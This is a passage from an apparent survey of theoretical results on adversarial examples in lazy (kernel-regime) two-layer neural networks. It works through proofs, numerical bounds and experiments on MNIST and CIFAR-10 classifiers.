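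These ReLU proofs fail when the width grows exponentially with a power of $d$, which left open whether extreme width makes networks robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, showed that it doesn't. Their result has no upper limit on width and also covers the infinitely wide limit. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples. He showed that each of the two predictions covers a sizeable share of the rotated copies of an input, so in high dimension almost every copy lies close to the boundary between them.

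A random network's predictions are useless, so its fragility doesn't explain why a good classifier is fragile. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Wang and colleagues answered this for two-layer networks whose weights remain close to their random starting values after training.

### The theorem for lazy networks

The network is

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\sigma(w_s^\top x),$$

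where $\sigma$ is the ReLU and each $a_s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and stays fixed. Each hidden vector $w_s$ starts at a random $w_{s,0}$ with independent standard Gaussian entries. A network counts as lazy if every neuron satisfies

$$\|w_s-w_{s,0}\|\le\frac{C_0}{\sqrt m}$$

for a constant $C_0$. With $C_0=10$ and 10,000 neurons, each vector may move by 0.1. Its starting length at $d=784$ is about 28.

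Theorem 3.1 fixes an input $x$ and then draws the starting weights. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, every lazy network around that start gives different predictions at $x$ and at $x+\eta\nabla_x f(x)$, where $|\eta|=C_2/\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2$. The width has to satisfy

$$\max\big\{d^{2.4},\,C_3\log(1/\gamma)\big\}\;\le\;m\;\le\;C_4\exp(d^{0.24}),$$

and none of the constants depends on $m$ or $d$.

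This result is much stronger than a statement about one trained network because it holds for every choice of weights near the random starting weights. Even if someone chose those weights after the start was drawn, knowing $x$ and its correct label, the attack would still work.

A bound on the robust error follows. If the prediction differs between two allowed points, at least one prediction is wrong, so $x$ counts as a robust error whatever its label. The share of inputs without such a pair of points is at most $\gamma$ on average over random starts, so it exceeds one tenth with probability at most $10\gamma$. With probability at least $1-10\gamma$, all lazy networks around the start therefore have a robust error of at least 0.9, at a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds for any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere.

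### The three bounds in the proof

Suppose $f(x)$ is positive and the attacker takes a step of length $s$ against the gradient. Write $G$ for the length of the gradient at $x$ and $\Delta$ for the most it can change within distance $s$. Then

$$f(x+\delta)\;\le\;f(x)-s\,(G-\Delta),$$

so the prediction flips as soon as $s$ exceeds $f(x)/(G-\Delta)$. The proof has to show that the output is small, that the gradient is large, and that the gradient stays nearly the same along the step.

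At the random starting weights, the output is a sum of $m$ terms with random signs, divided by $\sqrt m$, so its size is of order 1 at any width. Moving a neuron's weight vector by $C_0/\sqrt m$ changes its activation by at most that amount, so $m$ such changes, summed and divided by $\sqrt m$, change the output by at most $C_0$. If the weight vectors could move further than order $1/\sqrt m$, this bound would no longer be constant.

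The input gradient is

$$\nabla_x f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{s:\,w_s^\top x>0}a_s w_s.$$

About half the neurons are active, and each contributes a vector of squared length about $d$. Because the signs are random, the squared lengths add up, so the gradient starts with length about $\sqrt{d/2}$. Training can change the gradient by moving the active vectors, which changes it by at most $C_0$, or by switching neurons on or off. A neuron can switch only if $w_{s,0}^\top x$ lies within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of zero, and only on the order of $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ neurons are that close. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient keeps a length of at least $\sqrt d/4$.

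Between $x$ and $x+\delta$, the gradient changes only where a neuron switches on or off. The size of this change is easy to estimate for a single direction chosen in advance, but the attacker picks the direction after seeing the weights. Wang and colleagues therefore use a fine grid of possible perturbations to bound the change over all directions at once. Both limits on the width $m$ come from this part of the proof. The upper limit keeps $\log m$ below roughly $d^{1/4}$, so that the error terms grow more slowly than $\sqrt d$.

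### The bounds at 784 coordinates

The table shows how large these quantities are for a 28 × 28 image. The middle column gives rough estimates at the random start. The right-hand column gives Wang and colleagues' explicit bounds for $C_0=1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and the smallest permitted width, $784^{2.4}\approx8.8$ million neurons.

| Quantity | Typical value at the random start | Proved bound for lazy networks |
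|---|---|---|
| Size of the output | 0.71 | at most 3.7 |
| Length of the input gradient | 19.8 | at least 13 |
| Change of the gradient along the step | 3.3 | more than 1,730 |
| Step that flips the prediction | 0.043 | none guaranteed |

The middle column shows why the attack works. An output of 0.71 falls at a rate of at least $19.8-3.3=16.5$ per unit of distance, so a step of 0.043, about 4% of the input's length, is enough to bring it to zero. The estimate of 3.3 assumes that the step switches a share $s/\pi$ of the neurons, as a step in a typical direction would.

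The right-hand column shows how far real image sizes fall short of the dimensions the proof needs. One term in the bound on the gradient's change is $327\,d^{1/4}$ when $C_0=1$, which is 1,730 at $d=784$ and drops below $\sqrt d/4$ only when $d$ passes about three trillion. The upper limit on width is only $141\,C_4$ at $d=784$, so no width qualifies unless $C_4$ is above 60,000. With $C_4=1$, the upper limit exceeds the lower one only above about three million coordinates, the size of a 1,000 × 1,000 colour image. The theorem therefore covers very high dimensions, and evidence for ordinary ones has to come from experiments.

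### Experiments on handwritten zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They shrank the images to vary $d$ between 25 and 784, and used network widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and stopped if any neuron moved more than $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its start. Every network had a clean test error below 1%.

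For each test image, they then found the smallest perturbation along the gradient that flips the prediction. The gradient grew roughly like $\sqrt d$, and the perturbation's size relative to the input shrank like $1/\sqrt d$, as the theorem predicts. At $d=784$, even the widest network has only about 1/90 of the neurons the theorem requires, so the pattern holds well outside the proof's conditions. Raising $C_0$ from 10 to 40 increased the perturbation needed to flip the prediction.

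A second set of experiments used adversarial training. Each round ran a 100-step PGD attack, updated the weights, and returned any neuron that had left the permitted region to its edge. With 1,000 neurons and $C_0=10$, the networks resisted perturbations shorter than about $5/\sqrt d$, which is 0.18 at $d=784$. Slightly above that length, robust test accuracy fell to zero.

Wang and colleagues then fixed the attack length at 0.2 and $d$ at 784 and varied how far the neurons could move. When this limit fell below about $25/\sqrt m$, robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero. When it was just above that value, adversarial training produced networks that resisted the PGD attack completely.

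A simple estimate gives thresholds of the same order. If all the active neurons move by $C_0/\sqrt m$ in the most helpful direction, the output changes by about $C_0/2$. If the gradient has length $\sqrt{d/2}$, an attacker can undo this change with a step of $0.71\,C_0/\sqrt d$, or $7/\sqrt d$ for $C_0=10$. The measured value was $5/\sqrt d$. By the same estimate, withstanding an attack of length 0.2 requires a $C_0$ of at least 8, about a third of the measured 25. The real network needs more, plausibly because the same neurons have to move the output one way for zeros and the other way for ones.

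Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial robustness may require leaving the lazy regime, but their experiment supports only the weaker claim that the network needed a larger constant in the definition of that regime. The boundary they measured, $25/\sqrt m$, shrinks with the width just as the bound in that definition does, so a network slightly beyond it is still lazy with a constant of, say, 30.

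At moderate widths, a larger constant is hard to distinguish from changed features. With 10,000 neurons, a movement of $25/\sqrt m$ is 0.25, less than 1% of a neuron's starting length. But about a fifth of the neurons start close enough to zero on a given image for this movement to switch them on or off, whereas with a million neurons the share would be 2%. If the boundary keeps the same form at larger widths, robustness at this radius requires hardly any change in the features.

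### The reply to the convergence proofs

Wang and colleagues argue that their theorem does not contradict the one by Gao and colleagues, for two main reasons. First, Gao and colleagues assumed that the kernel's function space contains a robust classifier, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be wrong. Without this assumption, adversarial training is only guaranteed to come close to the best lazy network, which may itself be fragile. Second, even if the assumption holds, Gao and colleagues bound only the robust training loss, whereas the corollary by Wang and colleagues concerns robust test error.

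The corollary applies to training points as well as test points, because it holds for any distribution on the sphere, including the uniform distribution over the training points. Every lazy network therefore fails on at least 90% of the training points under attack, so with the usual losses its robust training loss can't be near zero.

The assumption is mild for many kernels, so the doubt about it isn't convincing either. Zhang and colleagues also proved, without the assumption, that a robust network exists close to the starting weights when the training points are separated.

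Differences in width are an unreliable way to reconcile Wang and colleagues' theorem with the convergence proofs. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, the theorem's upper limit is about $960\,C_4$ neurons, while the convergence proofs need a number of neurons with more than a thousand digits. But Montanari and Wu found that for random networks the upper limit was only a product of the proof technique, and the same may well be true of lazy networks.

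### Comparing the starting functions

The theorems are compatible because they start from different networks. None of the three papers makes the comparison below, which uses only their stated starting weights and movement limits.

In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the large gradient comes from the random function that the network computes before training. Lazy training adds a correction that can change the output by at most $C_0$. Because $C_0$ is fixed while the gradient grows like $\sqrt d$, the correction can't make the prediction robust.

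The two-layer networks of Gao and colleagues have no such gradient because their paired neurons make the starting function exactly zero. Wang and colleagues' proof adds up the squared lengths of independent random vectors, and that step fails here because the vectors cancel in pairs. Only the correction remains, and it can be as smooth as the kernel and the data allow.

Zhang and colleagues don't cancel the starting function, but they make it very small. Their output weights are $\pm m^{-1/3}$, and the hidden weights and biases have variance $1/m$. A neuron's input then has a typical size of $\sqrt{2/m}$. Adding $m$ terms with random signs gives a starting output of

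$$\sqrt m\cdot m^{-1/3}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m}=m^{-1/3}.$$

The same calculation for the gradient gives $\sqrt{d/2}\;m^{-1/3}$. Each neuron may move by $R/m^{2/3}$, so the output can change by as much as $m\cdot m^{-1/3}\cdot R/m^{2/3}=R$.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues, two layers | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting output | 0.71 | 0 | $m^{-1/3}$ |
| Starting input gradient | $\sqrt{d/2}$ | 0 | $\sqrt{d/2}\;m^{-1/3}$ |
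| The same gradient at $d=784$, $m=10^6$ | 19.8 | 0 | 0.198 |
| Largest change in output | $C_0$, a fixed constant | $R$, set by the data, the perturbations and the target loss | $R$, a polynomial in $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ |

In the last cell, $n$ is the number of training points, $\varepsilon$ the target loss and $\gamma$ the separation parameter from the convergence theorem. With a million neurons and $d=784$, a perturbation of length 0.05 changes Zhang and colleagues' starting function by about 0.01. The function's output is also about 0.01, so this change is enough to flip its sign. But once training has added a robust function with outputs near $\pm1$, a change of 0.01 hardly matters.

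The difference remains after rescaling. Wang and colleagues point out that multiplying all hidden weights by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged, so their theorem also covers scaled copies of lazy networks. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' hidden weights and biases by $\sqrt m$ gives them the standard starting size. Each neuron may then move by up to $R/m^{1/6}$, compared with $C_0/\sqrt m$ in Wang and colleagues' theorem. With a million neurons, these limits are $R/10$ and $C_0/1000$. Zhang and colleagues' networks are still lazy, since their neurons move by a vanishing fraction of their length as the width grows. But most of these networks lie far outside the region where Wang and colleagues proved fragility.

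Gao and colleagues' theorem for deep networks has no pairing, so the original reply that the best network in the permitted region may itself be fragile works there.

### Which lazy networks the theorem covers

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) also traces fragility to random starting weights, in this case those that training leaves unchanged. It covers ordinary training on data that lie in a linear subspace. The weight components orthogonal to the subspace receive no gradient, so they keep their random starting values however far the other components move. The proof shows that these unchanged components produce a large input gradient in directions orthogonal to the subspace, and it doesn't require lazy training.

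They also proved that a small perturbation in such a direction flips the prediction, though only for narrow networks. Principal component analysis puts 90% of the variance of MNIST in 86 of its 784 directions. Even if the images had no component in the other 698, this theorem's conditions would allow at most three hidden neurons. Still, starting from smaller weights or penalizing large ones can make the trained network more robust in these directions, which fits the explanation.

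The theorem of Wang and colleagues therefore covers two-layer lazy networks that keep a random starting function of ordinary size and whose output changes during training by at most a constant independent of $d$. Many practical lazy networks start with such a function. But fixed features alone don't make a network fragile. If the starting function is zero or negligible, the theorem doesn't apply, and robustness depends on the kernel and the data.

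## Which fixed-feature models are robust after ordinary training

Several papers work out which kernels and data make a lazy network fragile, using models simple enough that one can calculate how sensitive their output is to input changes. They all study ordinary training on clean inputs, so they provide only a baseline for adversarial training.

### A quadratic target with unlimited data

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, gave the learner unlimited data, which rules out sampling error and label noise as causes of fragility. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors with $d$ coordinates, and the network has to learn

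$$f_\star(x)=x^\top Bx-\mathrm{tr}(B),$$

where $B$ is a fixed symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. The network has $m$ hidden neurons, and $m$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\rho=m/d$.

Their robustness measure is the mean squared length of the input gradient,

$$\mathfrak S(f)^2=\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2.$$

An attacker who moves $x$ by a small distance $\delta$ can change the output by about $\delta\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$, so the mean squared change is about $\delta^2\,\mathfrak S(f)^2$. Dohmatob and Bietti divide $\mathfrak S(f)^2$ by its value for the target, $4b$, where $b$ is the sum of the squared entries of $B$. A relative sensitivity of 1 means the model is as sensitive to perturbations as the target, and lower values mean more robustness. They also divide the test error by the error of a model that always outputs zero.

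They compare three models. In the random-feature model, the hidden weights keep their random starting values and training fits only the output weights. The tangent model linearizes the network in its hidden weights, at first leaving out the function the network computes at initialization. The fully trained network is the only one that learns features. Stochastic gradient descent moves its hidden weights until the network computes the best rank-$m$ approximation to $B$.

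The formulas simplify if the activation is quadratic, $B$ is a multiple of the identity and the random weights have the same variance in every direction. The last two columns give test error and relative sensitivity for $b=1$.

| Model | Test error | Relative sensitivity | $m=d/2$ | $m=3d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | $1+1/b$ | $1/b$ | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Random features | $1/(1+\rho)$ | $\rho/(1+\rho)$ | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
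| Tangent model, no starting function | $1-\rho$, or 0 if $\rho\ge1$ | $\rho$, or 1 if $\rho\ge1$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Fully trained network | $1-\rho$, or 0 if $\rho\ge1$ | $\rho$, or 1 if $\rho\ge1$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

In each trained model the two numbers add up to 1, which Dohmatob and Bietti describe as a trade-off between test error and robustness. The reason is Pythagoras' theorem. A least-squares fit is orthogonal to the error it leaves, so the mean squares of the two add up to the mean square of the target. For quadratic functions with mean zero, $\mathfrak S(f)^2$ is always twice the mean square. A model is therefore less sensitive than the target by exactly the share of the target that it has failed to learn. (The argument works for every $B$. Dohmatob and Bietti's general sensitivity formula for the tangent model disagrees with it when $B$ is not a multiple of the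 identity, apparently because their proof uses a fit that isn't the least-squares one.)

For random features with other activations, the sum tends to 1 as $\rho$ grows. The test error then approaches $1-\alpha^2$ and the relative sensitivity $\alpha^2$, where

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B\,\Gamma)}{\|B\|_F\,\|\Gamma\|_F}$$

measures how well the covariance $\Gamma$ of the random weights matches the target, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose the target depends on a single direction of the input. If the random weights favour no direction, $\alpha^2=1/d$, so at $d=450$ even a very wide random-feature model learns about 0.2% of the target. It's almost perfectly robust by this measure, but only because its output hardly varies. The fully trained network learns the target completely and has a relative sensitivity of 1.

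No trained model in the table is more sensitive than the target, so this setting gives no reason to think that fixed features cause fragility.

### What a badly scaled start contributes

The untrained network's relative sensitivity, $1/b$, depends on how large the target is compared with the random starting function. In Dohmatob and Bietti's simulations with $d=450$, the relative sensitivity is 1 for $B=I/\sqrt d$ and 450 for $B=I/d$.

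Theorem 6.2 of Dohmatob and Bietti puts the starting function back into the tangent model. It states that the starting function leaves the test error unchanged but adds its full sensitivity to that of the trained model. These claims can't both be true, because with $m\ge d$ the test error is zero, so the trained function equals the target and must have the target's gradient. The proof calculates the sensitivity of only the correction that training adds, leaving out the starting function. For a quadratic network, the starting function is a combination of the tangent features, so the best correction contains it with a minus sign and the two cancel. Dohmatob and Bietti report simulations that match the theorem, possibly because the plotted quantity also leaves out the starting function.

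Their appendix treats the same question more soundly for random features. It uses a ridge penalty $\lambda$ on the change in the output weights as a stand-in for early stopping. Along each eigenvector of the feature covariance with eigenvalue $\mu$, a fraction $\lambda/(\mu+\lambda)$ of the starting weights then remains after training. Without the penalty, none remains. For the quadratic activation, nearly all these eigenvalues are 2, so $\lambda=0.2$ leaves 1/11 of the starting weights and 1/121 of their sensitivity. If the starting weights have a relative sensitivity of 1, this adds less than 0.01 to the relative sensitivity after training. If they have a relative sensitivity of 450, it adds 3.7, and the test error rises by the same amount.

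A large random start therefore does harm when training can't cancel it. The one-step attack theorem for lazy networks is an extreme case because it limits weight movement too tightly for training to remove the starting gradient. Too little data has a similar effect. Chen, Li and Lin (2024) proved in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* that when a very wide network starts from an ordinary random function and learns from $n$ examples, its test error can't shrink faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, however smooth the target is. With ten input coordinates ($d=10$), reducing the error tenfold then takes more than 20,000 times as much data. Starting from two mirrored copies whose outputs cancel removes this limit. The theorem covers only clean error, but it shows that the effect of a random start can persist even after complete training when data are limited.

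### Fitting noisy labels

Limited data also let the model fit noise in the labels. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, proved a lower bound on what this costs. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For any weighted sum of kernel comparisons with the $n$ training points, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

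$$\mathfrak S(f)\;\gtrsim\;(\sigma^2-\text{training error})\,\sqrt n.$$

Here $\mathfrak S$ uses the gradient along the sphere. The bound covers infinitely wide random-feature and tangent models with common activations, including the ReLU, when $n$ is smaller than $d$. It also covers random-feature models whose width is proportional to $d$. It imposes no minimum gradient on a model that stops at a training error of $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2=0.25$ and 400 training points, a perfect fit requires a gradient of about 5, ignoring constants. The bound doesn't apply to adversarial training, which compares new inputs with perturbed training points instead of clean ones.

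Widening a finite random-feature model does not make it robust if it is trained to fit noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke had proved that any model with $p$ parameters that fits $N$ noisy labels has a sensitivity of at least order $\sqrt{Nd/p}$. This lower bound is small when $p$ is far above $Nd$, but that doesn't guarantee that such a large model is robust. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) defined sensitivity at a test point $z$ as $\|z\|\,\|\nabla_z f(z)\|$, which doesn't depend on the scale of the inputs, and counted a model as robust if this stays bounded as the problem grows. It showed that random-feature models fitted to noisy labels have a sensitivity of at least order $N^{1/6}$, no matter how far the width exceeds $N$ and $d$.

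The theorem requires $N$ to be well below $d^{1.5}$ and the activation's slope, averaged over Gaussian inputs, to be nonzero. It also has a technical upper limit on the width, just under $\exp(d^{1/8})$. At $d=784$ that limit is about ten neurons, ignoring constants, so the theorem is only a guide at real image sizes. The guaranteed growth is also slow, because going from a thousand to a million training points raises $N^{1/6}$ by a factor of 3.2.

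The proof first shows that the sensitivity is at least half the standard deviation of the noise times a quantity that doesn't depend on the labels. This bound is zero without noise, so the result is compatible with Dohmatob and Bietti's robust random-feature models, which are trained on enough data to average out any noise.

### What the activation's symmetry changes

Bombari and colleagues also proved that some tangent models are robust while fitting noisy labels. They used smooth even activations ($\phi(-u)=\phi(u)$), such as $u^2$.

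The effect of this symmetry is visible in the kernel. If all inputs have length $\sqrt d$, the kernel of a very wide model is a function $h(t)$, where $t=x^\top z/d$ is the cosine of the angle between a training point $x$ and a test point $z$. Fitting the noise at $x$ adds a multiple of $h(t)$ to the output, which raises the sensitivity at $z$ by up to the same multiple of $|h'(t)|$. Unrelated points in high dimension are almost orthogonal, so the relevant slope of $h$ is the one near $t=0$.

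For random features, the kernel's slope at $t=0$ is the square of the activation's average slope. An even activation rises on one side as much as it falls on the other, so its average slope is zero and the kernel is flat at $t=0$. At $d=784$, a typical $t$ for unrelated points is 1/28, where $h(t)=t^2$ has slope 0.07, compared with 1 for $h(t)=t$. With the smaller slope, noise fitted at one training point has little effect on the gradient at unrelated points.

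The tangent kernel for the hidden weights is

$$h(t)=t\;\mathbb E\big[\phi'(u)\,\phi'(v)\big],$$

where $u$ and $v$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $t$. If $\phi$ is even, the expectation is an odd function of $t$, and multiplying by $t$ makes $h$ even and flat at zero. For the ReLU the expectation is 1/4 at $t=0$, so the kernel has a slope there.

The theorem covers networks with two mirrored halves of $k$ neurons each, so the starting function is zero. If $N$ is at most of order $k$, the sensitivity is at most of order

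$$\log k\,\sqrt{\frac Nk}.$$

The model becomes robust once $k$ exceeds $N$ by a factor of about $\log^2 k$, even if the labels are pure noise. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the lower bound of Bubeck and Sellke, so no model with the same number of parameters could do much better.

But the proof also requires $k$ to be at most of order $d$. It therefore guarantees robustness only when the number of training examples is at most a constant times the input dimension, which is 784 for 28 × 28 images. With an even activation, these networks also can't learn a linear function, because they have no biases and so give $x$ and $-x$ the same output. The theorem bounds sensitivity but not test error.

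The two theorems differ in both the model and the activation, so they don't show which matters. Symmetry of the activation seems to matter more than the choice between random and tangent features. Bombari and colleagues trained both kinds of model with $u^2$, which is even, and with $\tanh$, which isn't, on synthetic data and on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the synthetic data, the sensitivity of both models kept falling with width for $u^2$ and levelled off for $\tanh$. In the tangent model it levelled off at about ten times the value for $u^2$. The gap between the activations was still visible on real images. Dohmatob's theory is consistent with this, because his infinite-width bound requires a kernel with nonzero slope at $t=0$ and so excludes the absolute value, which is also even.

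### Low clean risk with high adversarial risk

A model that fits noise can still predict well on clean inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that such a model can still be very vulnerable to attack in the tangent regime. When a linearized two-layer ReLU network is trained until it fits its noisy labels exactly, its clean risk goes to zero as the number of training points $n$ grows, but its adversarial risk grows without limit for any fixed perturbation radius. Clean and adversarial risk are mean squared distances from the true function, without an attacker and with one, respectively.

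A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose fitting the noise adds a weight vector $u$ of length 10, spread over many input directions in which the data have a variance of only 0.0001. On clean inputs, $u$ adds a mean squared error of $0.0001\times10^2=0.01$. But an attacker can move the input along $u$ regardless of the data's variance, and a step of length 0.1 changes the output by 1. Hao and Zhang's lower bound on the adversarial risk is proportional to the noise variance. They also point out that for linear models, an exact fit to noiseless labels is a projection of the true weights, and so stays robust.

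Their assumptions are strong. The inputs must have many more coordinates than there are training points, but CIFAR-10 images have far fewer. In one of their examples, with $n$ training points and $n^2$ coordinates, the lower bound on adversarial risk grows like $n^{1/5}$ and the upper bound on clean risk shrinks like $n^{-1/8}$. For a million training points, these are about 16 and 0.18, ignoring constants. Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the tangent kernel to a linear model.

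Their own theorems keep the number of coordinates fixed and vary only the length of training. They use a wide ReLU network with a mirrored start, so the features, activation and zero starting function are the same throughout. If training stops at the right time, the adversarial risk at radius $r$ falls at the best rate any method can achieve for targets of the same smoothness. The risk is at least of order $\log(nr^d)$ if training continues until the network fits the noise.

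The logarithm arises because the fitted function passes through the noisy training labels. About $nr^d$ training points lie within the attacker's reach, so the attacker can move the input to the one with the largest label error, and the largest of $M$ squared Gaussian errors grows like $\log M$. Hou and colleagues prove the same divergence for a kernel with a narrow spike added. Its clean risk vanishes because a random test point rarely lands on a spike, but an attacker can move the input onto one.

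This bound needs a lot of data in all but the lowest dimensions. With five coordinates and $r=0.05$, $nr^d$ exceeds 1 only above 3.2 million training points. In experiments with far smaller samples, Hou and colleagues still found that adversarial risk fell and then rose during training. The risk at radius zero did the same, so part of the rise was ordinary overfitting. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that a two-layer network that learns features also ends up non-robust after ordinary training on structured data.

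## Splitting a kernel classifier into robust and non-robust features

When the random starting function has no effect, a lazy network's robustness depends on its kernel and its data. Tsilivis and Kempe split such a classifier into separate features and measured which ones an attacker can exploit. They then kept only the robust features to try to get a robust classifier without adversarial training, but this failed on ten-class digit recognition.

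### An attack that needs no trained weights

The closed-form solution for a constant kernel is a weighted sum of comparisons with the training points:

$$f_t(x)=\sum_i c_i(t)\,\Theta(x,x_i),\qquad c(t)=\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta t\,\Theta(X,X)}\big)Y.$$

The coefficients don't depend on $x$, so the input gradient is $\nabla_x f_t(x)=\sum_i c_i(t)\,\nabla_x\Theta(x,x_i)$. To get a classification loss, Tsilivis and Kempe pass the output through the sigmoid $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, which turns it into a probability, and apply the cross-entropy loss. For a label $y=\pm1$, the gradient of the loss is

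$$\nabla_x L=\Big(\sigma(f_t(x))-\frac{1+y}{2}\Big)\nabla_x f_t(x).$$

The sigmoid always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the bracket is negative for $y=1$ and positive for $y=-1$. The best single step within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon$ is therefore

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big).$$

It is the best step only to first order, like any FGSM attack, but an attacker can calculate it from the architecture, the labelled training data and the training time before anyone trains the network.

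Tsilivis and Kempe tested this attack on two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden neurons. They trained the networks on MNIST and on the car and aeroplane classes of CIFAR-10, with a small learning rate that kept them close to the lazy regime. Throughout training, the kernel's loss gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the network's own. Perturbations computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as FGSM attacks on the networks themselves, and eventually drove it to about zero.

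These measurements used the trained output minus the initial output, so the fragility comes from what the kernel learned from the data. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, it comes instead from the large gradient of the random initial function.

The result also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that networks trained on similar data pick up similar non-robust features. In the lazy regime, the explanation is more direct, because networks with the same architecture and data approach the same function whatever their random seeds. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the similarity between kernels of different depths could also explain transfer across depths. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks trained with different kinds of objective,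 such as supervised classification and contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognize altered copies of the same image.

### One feature per eigenvector

Let $v_i$ be the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix $\Theta(X,X)$, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_i$ their eigenvalues. At the end of training, the coefficients are $c=\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y=\sum_i\mu_i^{-1}v_i\,(v_i^\top Y)$. The classifier is then a sum of $n$ kernel features:

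$$f_\infty(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n f^{(i)}(x),\qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{v_i^\top Y}{\mu_i}\;\Theta(x,X)\,v_i.$$

The factor $v_i^\top Y$ measures how much of the labels lies along the eigenvector $v_i$. On the training points, the feature's values are $v_i\,(v_i^\top Y)$, the projection of the labels onto $v_i$. The kernel extends these values to a new input by comparing it with every training point. Before training converges, each feature is multiplied by $1-e^{-\eta\mu_i t}$.

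The input gradient splits in the same way. For two classes, the gradient of the loss also becomes a sum,

$$\nabla_x L(f_\infty(x),y)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\nabla_x L(f^{(i)}(x),y),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\sigma(f_\infty(x))-\frac{1+y}{2}}{\sigma(f^{(i)}(x))-\frac{1+y}{2}}.$$

Every $\alpha_i$ is positive because its numerator and denominator have the same sign. This lets us see which features an attack exploits at a given input. The FGSM perturbation itself does not split by feature in the same way, because FGSM sums the gradients before taking the sign.

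### Two training points with opposite labels

The smallest interesting case has two training points, $x_1$ with label $+1$ and $x_2$ with label $-1$, and the kernel matrix

$$\Theta(X,X)=\begin{pmatrix}1&r\\ r&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has eigenvalue $1+r$, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ has eigenvalue $1-r$. The labels $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal to the first eigenvector, so its feature is zero everywhere. The second supplies the whole classifier:

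$$f_\infty(x)=\frac{\Theta(x,x_1)-\Theta(x,x_2)}{1-r}.$$

As the points approach each other, $r$ tends to 1 and the weight $1/(1-r)$ grows without limit, because the two kernel values become nearly equal and the classifier must magnify their small difference to output $+1$ at one point and $-1$ at the other. For the two-layer ReLU kernel in Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments, rescaled so that each unit vector has kernel value 1 with itself, two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ have $r=(1-\theta/\pi)\cos\theta$. The last column of the table below gives the average slope of the output along the arc between the points.

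| Angle between the points | $r$ | Weight $1/(1-r)$ | Average slope, $2/\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 30° | 0.722 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 10° | 0.930 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| 1° | 0.9943 | 175 | 115 |

Training is also slow in this direction because the error shrinks like $e^{-\eta(1-r)t}$, so points 1° apart take 175 times as long to fit as points at a right angle. If both labels were $+1$, only the first eigenvector would contribute, with a weight of $1/(1+r)$, and the points could move together without harm.

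The decision boundary lies halfway between the two points at every $r$, and no classifier that gets both right can put it farther from both, so the steep slope here isn't a flaw in the kernel. But the example shows where small eigenvalues come from and why fitting them requires a steep slope. Hou and colleagues proved a general version for deep ReLU tangent kernels: the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is proportional, up to constant factors, to the smallest distance between two training points.

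With a smoother kernel, the magnification also affects inputs far from both points. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$ and two points 0.1 apart, the weight is about 200. At one unit from their midpoint on the line through them, the output has magnitude about 12, although the labels are $\pm1$.

### Which features are robust on real images

Tsilivis and Kempe computed the features for fully connected tangent kernels with one to five layers and convolutional ones with one or two. They treated each feature as a classifier, measuring its usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images and its robustness by its accuracy on the same images after an FGSM attack on that feature alone. The attack radius was 0.3 for MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and 8/255 for the two CIFAR-10 classes. These definitions use accuracy, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used correlation with the label. The robustness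 criterion is also lenient, because a feature counts as non-robust only if the attack lowers its accuracy to about zero.

The leading features looked much the same across architectures, and some were easy to interpret. On a picture of a car, the fourth seemed to respond to the dominant colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. Many of the first 100 features predicted the class on clean images but failed almost completely under attack, and these looked like noise to a person. They are direct examples of the useful non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had inferred from retraining experiments.

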